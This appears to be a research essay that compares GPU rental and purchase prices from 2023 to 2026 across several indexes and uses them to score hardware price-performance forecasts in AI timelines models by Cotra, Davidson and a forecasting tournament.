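Cheah, who co-founded a company that runs open AI models for customers, recalls in *$2 H100s* (2024) that H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and then passed $8. The best public source for a consistent trend is SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which includes two H100 price histories. The composite averages prices from many kinds of provider, and the contract column gives the middle half of the prices in a survey.

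| Period | Composite ($/hour) | One-year contracts ($/hour) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | 2.10–2.70 |

From 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell by 57 percent and the midpoint of the contract range by 44 percent. Contract customers paid much less in 2023, so the $8 peak overstates what most computation cost that year. But Cheah describes startups that accepted more expensive contracts to get to the front of the queue, committing to three to five years at over $4 an hour and often paying at least half in advance.

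Some of those startups helped to bring rental prices down. According to Cheah, many stopped training their own models once good open ones appeared, and resold the computing time they had reserved. Delayed H100 shipments arrived at about the same time, and the largest developers moved to their own clusters. By August 2024, customers could rent an H100 at auction for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that smaller providers drove the price cuts in 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged.

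Cheah estimated that a new H100 cost at least $50,000 to install and run, excluding electricity and cooling, and would lose money over five years if it initially rented for less than $1.65 an hour. This assumes that the rent gradually halves over that period, averaging about $1.24 an hour, or $54,000 in total if the chip is never idle. The contract price in October 2025 was barely above $1.65, so rents could not have fallen much further without discouraging new supply.

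### The rise of 2026

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38 percent in the five months to March 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although Blackwell had been on sale for more than a year and should have made the H100 less attractive.

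The B200's rental price rose much more on the index published by Ornn, a company that tracks the price of computation. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that it went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. The Chinese financial news report *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) gives a price of $8.92 for early December, up from $6.38 three months before and nearly four times Tunguz's figure for early March.

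Even the six-year-old A100's spot rent rose by 20 percent between March and September 2026, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. Over the same months, the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74 to 90 percent, and the number listed grew by 13 percent. These figures imply that customers were renting about 37 percent more A100s at a higher price.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for four chips on 28 November, which at least allows a comparison between generations on one date:

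| Chip | Rent ($/hour) | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | 6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | 9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | 10.85 | −5.7% |

The article does not name the index. The index's B200 price is within 7 percent of Ornn's figure for early December, which makes it more credible. The H200 price is harder to believe, because the chip is an H100 with more memory, yet its rental price in the index is 2.3 times the H100's. The H200 price also rose almost 15 percent in a week, which suggests that few H200s were being rented.

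### Why the indexes disagree

Other data show a much smaller rise for the B200. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise* puts its rental price at slightly under $5 an hour in January 2026 and $5.50 to $5.80 in August, a rise of 10 to 20 percent. That January price is more than twice Ornn's price for early March. SemiAnalysis' composite put the B200 at $3.68 around April, and some customers were trying to get interruptible B200s from Amazon at $14. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the data company Silicon Data's indexes, records a 24 percent rise for the B200 in March. It also quotes the company's head of research, who in June saw only modest increases and no "dramatic swings".

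The indexes cover different kinds of rental:

- **One-year contracts.** SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month, and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranged itself. Most rental business takes place under contracts of six months or longer, at prices that the parties don't publish.
- **Mixed prices.** SemiAnalysis' composite combines the prices of large clouds, smaller GPU clouds and marketplaces, and gives the large clouds more weight. For the H100 it adds the contract survey.
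- **Spot prices.** Ornn tracks short-term rents, which respond fastest to a shortage.
- **Advertised and completed rentals.** An advertised price is what a provider asks, and it may find no customer at that price.

In October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was more than a fifth below the median advertised rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the index, at $2.74 an hour, with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. The completed rentals came from neoclouds, which are young cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. The index also gives more weight to large rentals, which probably get discounts.

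An advertised price can also stay the same throughout a shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually keep the on-demand price fixed while the share of machines rented varies, and change the price only when too many machines are idle or none are left. This may be why the H100 composite stayed at about $2.80 from October 2025 to March 2026 while one-year contract prices rose by 38 percent. By February nobody could rent an H100 on demand, so the posted price was no longer informative.

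The one-year contract price is the best basis for an H100 trend, because it covers the part of the market where most of the money is spent and its method is public. There is good evidence that B200 rents rose in 2026, but not of how much. The fourfold increase that Ornn reports starts from an unusually low price. Tunguz notes that new supply had pushed the B200's rent to within $0.28 of the H200's in November 2025, so part of the later rise was a recovery.

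On 1 December 2026, S&P Global began publishing daily rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, as 吳 reported in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026). It lists on-demand and interruptible rents separately, both per GPU-hour and per million tokens of output. A common standard may make rents easier to compare, but cloud companies and traders still have to adopt these prices as one.

### What pushed rents up

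SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for inference, especially from AI agents that work through long tasks and from image and video generators. It cites as evidence Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. Supply was growing too. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power customers bought each quarter grew 6.6-fold between early 2024 and late 2025, and that much new capacity would have pushed rents down without a large rise in demand.

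Tunguz offers weaker evidence that newer models in particular need Blackwell chips. He observes that jumps in the B200's rental price came around the time of major model releases. But developers release major models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

Supply also grew more slowly than it might have. Prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Large AI developers also renewed their contracts for older chips, which kept those chips off the market. By spring, customers had reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September. This explanation fits the timing well, since contract rents began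 rising sharply in January and February, just after memory prices did.

The evidence for a power shortage is less direct. 吳 cites a 451 Research estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the GPU servers that manufacturers expect to ship. The estimate concerns future needs, so it doesn't show that a lack of power raised rents in 2026. But if data centres are the bottleneck, servers could pile up unsold while rents for installed chips stay high.

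Something like this may have begun in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus over a few weeks. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers think some startups reserved too much capacity, as others had in 2023. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic returned chips. He expects American limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres to free up more capacity.

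The indexes showed no sustained fall by early December. 中财网 reports that spot rents were broadly stable, apart from a small, one-off drop in on-demand prices after a change in regulation. SpaceX's reduced rent was still above Ornn's B200 price. A large provider might cut an unusually high price in a stable market, although the cut could also be an early sign of a fall.

In the longer term, rents may fall because AI developers are earning less for each token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes falling token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used more tokens, but growth in their total spending slowed sharply. Developers can pay higher rents for a while by generating more tokens per GPU-hour or raising money from investors, but probably not if rents keep rising as fast as they did in 2026.

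### Longer lives for old chips

Rising rents for old chips are evidence against the assumption that a GPU becomes worthless after three or four years. In 2025, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of GPUs over six years in their accounts. Spread over four years, a $50,000 H100 costs its owner $1.43 an hour before electricity and financing, compared with $0.95 over six.

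H100 rental prices give mixed evidence on how fast chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps 72 percent of its value each year, which leaves about 39 percent after 2.9 years. The one-year contract price fell only to 77 percent of its starting level over about the same length of time, from the first half of 2023 to March 2026. The composite fell to 42 percent in about two and a half years, which is close to what the assumption predicts. But the composite started near the peak of a shortage, so part of its fall came from the shortage easing rather than from chips ageing. Rent is also an imperfect measure of value, since a chip with fewer working years left is worth less even if its rent has not fallen.

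Ornn's rent estimates provide the strongest support for long GPU lives. The estimated rent for an A100 on a five-year contract is 80 percent of the one-month rent, compared with 60 percent for the H100 and 54 percent for the B200. The A100 would be more than eleven years old when such a contract ended. However, these are Ornn's analysts' own estimates, and no provider has to rent at those prices.

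The A100 can compete because some work gains little from a faster chip. Ornn calculated the rental cost of running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. At full use, a million tokens of output cost $0.12 on an A100 and $0.27 on an H100. The two figures come from different software set-ups, so the size of the gap is unreliable. For an older model that uses all its parameters, the cost was an estimated $0.28 on an A100 and $0.26 on an H100. Ornn doesn't claim that open models caused the rise in A100 rents.

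Tunguz draws the opposite conclusion from Ornn's own index. The B200's premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 in late April, which he takes as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need new hardware. The H200 did lose value relative to the B200, but it was renting for about $3.15 an hour by then, more than the B200 had rented for in early March. An owner recovers an older chip's purchase price from the rent it earns, regardless of what newer chips earn.

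Using a chip for six years instead of four gives its owner 50% more computation per dollar, if electricity and repairs stay affordable. Cotra had expected longer lives to come from slower progress in chip design. In 2026 they came from a shortage of chips, so a surplus could shorten them again. A chip that still earns money may not be good enough for a leading training run. Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it covers only that narrower use, so it is consistent with older chips still earning rent from inference.

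Renters don't share in this gain because they pay the higher rents that keep old chips in service. At Cheah's cost of $50,000, an H100 running at 40 percent utilisation for five years gives its owner about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar before electricity. That is 1.5 times what a renter got on a one-year contract in October 2025 and 2.1 times what a renter got in March 2026.

### What a rented dollar buys

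At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, an H100 performs 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour and a B200 performs 3.24 × 10^18. Dividing these figures by the hourly rent gives the computation per dollar. The "implied" prices are those EconoTimes reported for 28 November.

| Date | Chip and type of price | Rent ($/hour) | FLOP per dollar (× 10^17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | H100, short-term | 8.00 | 1.8 |
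| First half of 2023 | H100, one-year contract | 3.05 | 4.7 |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 | 8.4 |
| October 2025 | H100, composite | 2.84 | 5.0 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 | 6.1 |
| March 2026 | H100, composite | 2.80 | 5.1 |
| March 2026 | B200, Ornn spot | 2.31 | 14.0 |
| Late November 2026 | H100, implied | 2.95 | 4.8 |
| Late November 2026 | B200, implied | 9.52 | 3.4 |
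| Early December 2026 | B200, Ornn spot | 8.92 | 3.6 |

On one-year H100 contracts, computation per dollar rose 1.8-fold from 2023 to October 2025, but more than half of that gain was lost by March 2026. On Ornn's index, computation per dollar on a B200 fell by about three quarters between March and December 2026 because its rental price rose.

In late November, the B200 was 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but cost 3.2 times as much to rent, so the H100 provided about 40 percent more peak arithmetic per dollar for training in 16 or 8 bits. The B200 was better value only for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support.

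Customers seem to have been paying largely for memory. The implied hourly rents for the H100, H200 and B200 were 3.7, 4.9 and 5.3 cents per gigabyte of memory. They varied much more per petaFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, at $2.98, $6.96 and $4.23. This pattern is consistent with a market in which most new demand comes from inference, and it makes rental prices a less reliable measure of training costs.

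Large developers usually rent on longer terms. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt, and five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt. If all the contracts were for GB300s, the five-year ones would cost $2.30 to $4.45 per GPU-hour and the short ones about $9.50, which is close to the late-November price of a B200.

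A long commitment doesn't guarantee a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure future capacity. Ornn estimates that rent under a one-year B200 contract is 98 percent of the one-month rent, but that a five-year contract is much cheaper. Providers have good reason to offer the five-year discount, because a long contract from a reliable customer lets them borrow cheaply and protects them if rents fall.

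At 40 percent utilisation, the five-year prices work out to between 8 × 10^17 and 1.6 × 10^18 BF16 FLOP per dollar. That is two to four times what a spot customer got from a B200 in early December.

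## Scoring the forecasts against the three generations

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time fits the three generations well. Between the A100 and Blackwell, 16-bit performance per dollar of hardware doubled every 1.9 to 3.2 years, depending on the prices used. Her forecasts of the price-performance level in 2025 were less accurate. The 2020 forecast was two to eight times too low, and the 2022 forecast was about three times too high for a developer who paid for a whole data centre. Errors of this size change the model's forecast dates by only a year or two, because spending and algorithms have grown much faster than price-performance.

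### The growth rate

Epoch AI's scores for bit-operations per dollar, which use module prices, give a doubling time of 7.0 years from the A100 to the H100 and 3.0 years from the A100 to the GB200. From the H100 to the GB200, the result is 1.8 years with the H100's price in early 2023 and 2.5 years with its lower price in 2025. Only the 1.8 is consistent with the other two figures, because the doublings in the two steps have to add up to the doublings over the whole period:

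2.4 ÷ 7.0 + 2.0 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 4.4 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 1.5 doublings

A high H100 price makes price-performance growth look slow from the A100 to the H100 and fast from the H100 to Blackwell. It doesn't affect the comparison between the A100 and Blackwell, so that comparison is the best test of a forecast.

The table gives doubling times in years. Each row uses the same H100 price for both steps.

| Speed and prices | A100 to H100 | H100 to Blackwell | A100 to Blackwell |
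|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations, modules, A100 at its 2023 price, GB200 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 16-bit, modules, A100 at its estimated 2020 price, GB200 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 16-bit, servers, Pascal's H100 price, GB200 rack | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 16-bit, servers, Patel and Wong's H100 price, GB300 rack for the largest buyers | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 16-bit, servers, Pascal's H100 price, GB300 rack in small orders | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
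| FP32, modules, A100 at its estimated 2020 price, B200 | 3.1 | 29 | 5.2 |
| Smallest floating-point format, same modules | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is adjusted for inflation, and only from 2023. American consumer prices rose by nearly a quarter between mid-2020 and the end of 2024, so adjusting the 16-bit rows would shorten the doubling times in the last column by about three to seven months. Cotra's model uses 2020 dollars, so the adjusted figures are the better comparison. Her forecast of 2.5 years is near the slow end of those adjusted doubling times.

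In the 4.4 years between the A100 and the GB200, price-performance rose 3.2-fold at module prices (using the A100's estimated 2020 price) and 4.8-fold at server prices. Cotra's rate would have produced a 3.4-fold rise. Epoch AI's 2022 doubling times give 4.4-fold for GPUs used in machine learning (2.07 years) and 2.8-fold for the best GPUs (2.95 years). The tournament's doubling time of 4.1 years gives 2.1-fold, and CSET's constant price gives no gain.

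The price data are too imprecise to distinguish between doubling times of 2.07, 2.5 and 2.95 years. A 25 percent error in a single price could change the 3.2-fold gain to between 2.6-fold and 4.0-fold, giving a doubling time of 3.2 to 2.2 years. The data do rule out a constant purchase price, and they suggest that 4.1 years is too long.

#### The right rate for the wrong arithmetic

Epoch AI's 2022 trends describe FP32 arithmetic without tensor cores, and by that measure progress nearly stopped with Blackwell. Older estimates of slower progress come closer to the table's doubling time of 5.2 years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* gave a range of 3.0 to 4.8 years and found no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017. Bergal's estimate of 5.1 years almost matches the table, though three data-centre chips are a small sample and consumer cards may have improved faster.

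Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years for all GPUs was about right for AI developers, mostly because tensor cores made up for the slowdown in FP32. It gave a good forecast of the price of AI training to anyone who used it for that in 2022, although the data behind it gave little reason to expect this.

#### Two limits of this test

Cotra's rate formally applies from 2025 and the tournament's from 2024 to 2050, so most of the evidence predates the forecast periods, and Rubin is the first real test. At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, Rubin delivers 80 percent more FP8 speed per dollar than the GB300. That gain equals 2.1 years of growth at Cotra's rate, and Rubin follows the GB300 by about a year and a half. Progress is therefore ahead of her forecast for developers who train in 8 bits, but behind it for those who still train in 16, because BF16 speed per dollar fell.

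Renters saw much less progress than buyers. A rented H100 gave about as much computation per dollar in late November 2026 as in early 2023, so CSET's assumption of a constant price fit those years surprisingly well. The assumption was wrong when measured from the A100 rental price that Lohn and Musser quoted in 2022. At that price, a dollar bought about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Even after the price rises of 2026, a renter got two to three times as much.

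### The level

The next table compares levels, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilisation and, for owners, four years of continuous use. The "Chips alone" figures use Epoch AI's module prices of $28,000 for the H100 in 2024, $37,300 for the GB200 in 2025 and $42,000 for the GB300 in late 2026.

"All costs" starts from the finding by Cottier and colleagues that chips make up 44 percent of hardware and energy costs, and adds a fifth for the building and staff. That last allowance is a guess. Together they make the full cost 2.7 times the price of the chip, or about $102,000 for a GB200:

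2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10^8 ÷ 102,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

The renter's figures are first for one-year H100 contracts, at the end of 2024 and in October 2025, and then for short-term rental, with the lower figure for a B200 and the higher for an H100.

| FLOP per dollar (× 10^17) | End of 2024 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, chips alone | 18 | 34 | 30 |
| Owner, all costs | 6.5 | 12 | 11 |
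| Renter | 7.1 | 8.4 | 3.4–4.8 |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast | – | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast | – | 38 | 64 |
| Tournament median | 7.0 | – | 9.7 |

Prices in five-year rental contracts can be used to check the guess about buildings and staff, since they have to cover all of the provider's costs. At those prices, a dollar bought between 8 × 10^17 and 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, a range that includes the all-costs figure.

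Cotra's 2020 value was too low for everyone in 2025. The fairest comparison is with renters, because she started from a rental price. For them, her value was too low by a factor of two, or 1.75 at the utilisation of one third that she assumed. That is a good result for a five-year forecast that she thought was probably wrong.

Her 2022 value is close to what an owner got if we count only the cost of the chips. At the 50 percent utilisation she assumed, a GB200 gives 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip dollar, slightly more than her 3.8 × 10^18. But she got that value by dividing a rental price by 2.5 to allow for large companies' discounts, so it should include everything a rent covers. With those costs included, her value was about three times too high, or two and a half times too high at her utilisation. She corrected the 2020 level by a factor of 9.4, when a factor of three would have been about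 right.

Google is a partial exception, because it avoids Nvidia's markup on the chip, though not the other costs.

#### Two real training runs

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates the computation used in two training runs, which allows a check that doesn't depend on assumed lifetimes. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on A100s in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost at $40 million, which gives 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. GPT-4.5, trained on H100s in 2024, possibly took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a comment under *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) cites an Epoch AI cost estimate of $400 million. That gives 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the all-costs figure for the end of 2024.

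In 2020 Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the estimates for GPT-4.5 are right, her compute forecast was nearly right because two errors offset each other. She overestimated spending by a factor of 2.5 and underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of about two. At her 2022 value for FLOP per dollar, $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times what GPT-4.5 used.

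#### The tournament's level

The tournament's question was about the retail price of a processor, so the forecasts should be compared with the price of the chip alone. On that basis, the median forecast of 7 × 10^17 was about 2.5 times too low. Even the top of the superforecasters' 90 percent range, 1.5 × 10^18, was below the figure for an H100 bought in 2024. The median almost exactly matches the price-performance of rented chips at the end of 2024, but only by luck, since nobody had asked the forecasters about rental prices.

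Hadshar used an Epoch AI estimate of about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar to judge that the tournament's figure and Cotra's 2022 value were both already inaccurate in 2023. An H100 bought for $30,000 reaches Epoch's figure only if it runs at peak speed for four years. At 40 percent utilisation it delivers 1.7 × 10^18, less than half of Cotra's value for 2025. Her forecast looks too low compared with peak speed but too high compared with what a training run achieves.

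Other reasonable assumptions about utilisation and lifetime don't change these verdicts for an owner who pays all costs. Running a GB200 at 30 percent for three years gives 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and running it at 50 percent for six years gives 2.3 × 10^18. Including the 1.33-fold speedup that Nvidia measured for FP8 training raises the upper figure to 3.1 × 10^18. The whole range lies between Cotra's two forecasts.

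### Her 2020 forecast in late 2026

From the start of 2025 to late 2026 is 1.9 years, so at Cotra's rate her 2020 forecast grows to:

4 × 10^17 × 2^(1.9 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

At late November 2026 prices, an H100 rented short-term gave about 30 percent less performance per dollar than forecast, and a B200 gave half the forecast amount. To match the forecast, an H100 would have to rent for $2.09 an hour instead of $2.95, and a B200 for $4.76 instead of $9.52.

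Rented chips fell below the forecast for computation per dollar only recently. In October 2025, one-year H100 contracts gave almost 70 percent more computation per dollar than forecast for that date, and in March 2026 they still gave about 10 percent more. The late-November prices come from an index with an unusually large price gap between chips, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, particularly for the H100. Ornn's early-December price for the B200 gives nearly the same result.

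Developers that own their GPUs are still above the forecast. One that bought GB300s gets about 60 percent more than 6.8 × 10^17 after paying every cost, and would fall below the forecast only if the full cost per GPU exceeded $185,000. Customers on five-year contracts are also above it. In 2026 the 2020 forecast is therefore too optimistic for developers that rent at short notice, but too conservative for those that committed early or built their own clusters. This second group includes most of the developers whose training runs Cotra was trying to forecast.

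### The verdicts

In this table, "optimistic" means that the forecast was higher than what a dollar actually bought, or that its growth was faster.

| Assumption | Value | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, Cotra | 2.5 years | About right | 16-bit speed per hardware dollar, A100 to Blackwell |
| Growth, Epoch AI, machine learning GPUs | 2.07 years | Slightly optimistic | Same, at module prices |
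| Growth, Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.46 years | About right | Same; optimistic for FP32 |
| Growth, Epoch AI, best GPUs | 2.95 years | About right | Same |
| Growth, AI Impacts | 3.0–4.8 years | Conservative | Same; slightly optimistic for FP32 |
| Growth, Barnett | 3–4 years | Slightly conservative | 16-bit speed per hardware dollar |
| Growth, tournament | 4.1 years | Conservative so far | Same, though the forecast runs to 2050 |
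| Growth, CSET | None | Conservative | Purchase prices; about right for H100 rents from 2023 to 2026 |
| Level for 2025, Cotra in 2020 | 4 × 10^17 | Conservative | Renters and owners |
| The same, extended to late 2026 | 6.8 × 10^17 | Optimistic | Short-term rents; conservative for owners |
| Level for 2025, Cotra in 2022 | 3.8 × 10^18 | Optimistic | All costs, or rents; about right for chips alone |
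| Level for 2024, tournament | 7 × 10^17 | Conservative | Retail chip price; about right for renters |

Barnett's forecast in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* fits the 3.2-year doubling time for buyers of small orders of GB300 racks. Buyers of the GB200 saw faster progress, and adjusting for inflation shortens every doubling time, so he was slightly wrong about the central estimate.

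### Two reviews of the wider forecasts

Hardware was one of three growth rates in Cotra's model, and two later reviews compared all three with what happened. The first review updates the model in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a successor to Cotra's. Davidson kept her comparison between the computation that training requires and the computation available, and added a feedback loop in which partly capable AI systems attract investment and speed up research. His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective computation as one able to do a fifth of it. With its original settings, his model gave a date of around 2040 for full automation of the economy.

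John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates. According to Crox, effective computation grew about 2.5-fold a year under the original settings, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. Each year, spending on training grew about 2.5-fold, hardware became 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective, and algorithms became three times as efficient.

His more debatable change was to estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and to extrapolate from there to full automation. This cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Crox admits that the 2.5 percent estimate is hard to support with data.

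| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Averaging over faster and slower scenarios, Crox arrived at 2030.

Scott Alexander drew on this work in his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten. By his comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation for AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. He called their forecasts of spending and of FLOP per dollar "pretty close". The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch AI put at 200 percent.

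Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. According to Crox, those numbers only bring the date forward to late 2034, and the rest of the change depends on his estimate of how much research AI could already automate. Correcting the growth rates accounts for about half of the difference.

#### Was the hardware forecast close?

Cotra's forecast of a doubling every 2.5 years is growth of 32 percent a year, just below Crox's range of 35 to 60 percent. Crox's range is equivalent to a doubling every 2.3 to 1.5 years.

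Crox says that the 35 percent depends on which years one measures and doesn't fit Epoch AI's other headline figures. Training computation grew 4.6-fold a year and spending 2.6-fold, which leaves annual growth of 77 percent to explain. Longer training runs, which Alexander's comparison lists as a separate factor, probably account for part of that growth. A developer that trains a model on the same chips for twice as long gets twice the computation without better hardware. The chip and server prices above support a figure near the bottom of Crox's range.

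"Pretty close" seems too generous a description of Davidson's forecast. Crox notes that hardware efficiency grew "very slowly" under the original settings, and that nearly all of the early growth in computation came from spending. To match Epoch AI's data, he had to raise the annual growth in inputs to hardware research from 1 to 14 percent.

#### The miss on algorithms

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI.

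That adjustment went the wrong way, but Alexander argued in a reply to a reader on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's dates would still have been far too late if she had rounded the study's figure in the other direction. The arithmetic supports him, since a halving every 16 months is 1.7-fold progress a year, well short of threefold. He attributes the difference to the choice of task, because later research found that progress on easy tasks can look ten times slower than progress on hard ones.

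A reader of Cotra's 2022 revision, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, asked whether she was still using a halving time of 2.5 years, because newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year. The tournament's superforecasters did better than Cotra on this measure, with an implied halving time of 1.6 years, though their question covered only image classification.

More recent estimates agree on a faster pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but they measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's 8 months refers to the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. The 7.5 months comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of running models at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year.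 They then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

That last calculation estimates algorithmic progress by removing hardware progress from the total, so an error in the hardware figure changes the algorithmic one. If hardware prices fell by less than assumed, algorithms must have improved by more. The effect is modest; replacing a 2.5-year doubling time with a 1.7-year one would lower a threefold estimate to about 2.6-fold.

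### What a hardware error does to the dates

If spending grows and algorithms improve at the rates Cotra assumed, a threefold error in FLOP per dollar moves her model's dates by only about 15 months. Her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was about three times too low for an owner paying all costs, which made the model's dates slightly late. The 2022 figure was about three times too high, which made them early by a similar amount.

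If price-performance doubles every 3 years instead of every 2.5, a dollar buys about a third as much computation in 2050. This delays the model's dates around 2050 by 15 months if spending is still growing quickly, or by about two years if spending has reached Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of American GDP. With the tournament's doubling time of 4.1 years, the delay is three to five years.

Recent growth in spending makes hardware improvements matter even less in the short run. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for one OpenAI site in 2026. Raw computing power grows about 160-fold over those four years. At the module prices used here, spending on chips grows about 47-fold, so better price-performance contributes only a factor of a little over three. Without that improvement, a developer increasing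 its spending at the same rate would have reached the same computing power a little over a year later.

#### The tournament's inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament's median forecasts into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of how much computation training requires. The chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to 20 percent, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes these changes mainly to the forecasts of spending growth, which had the largest effect, and of how long hardware prices take to halve.

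The two causes are unequal in size, as the results for 2050 from each set of inputs show. Cotra's projected spending would reach its ceiling by then, about $500 billion if American GDP grows by 3 percent a year from 2020. The superforecasters assumed spending of $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years.

| In 2050 | Cotra (2020) | Tournament median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4.1 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^19 | 7 |
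| Spending on the largest run | $500 billion | $0.3 billion | 1,700 |
| FLOP in the largest run | 2 × 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^28 | 12,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost four fifths of the gap in computation and hardware for the rest. If the drop in probability divides the same way, about 20 of the 26 percentage points came from spending and 6 from hardware. This split is rough because the model's probabilities don't fall evenly with computation, and because the tournament's faster algorithmic progress offset some of the loss.

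The superforecasters' most optimistic inputs give a firmer minimum for the effect of low spending. FLOP per dollar starts at 1.5 × 10^18 and doubles every 2.6 years, so a dollar buys more computation through 2050 than in Cotra's 2020 model. Algorithms also improve faster than in hers. Only spending is less favourable, at $70 million with a doubling every 6.7 years, yet the chance by 2050 is only 32 percent. Low spending by itself therefore lowered the chance by at least 14 percentage points. The median spending forecast was lower still, so spending must have had at least as large an effect in the median version.

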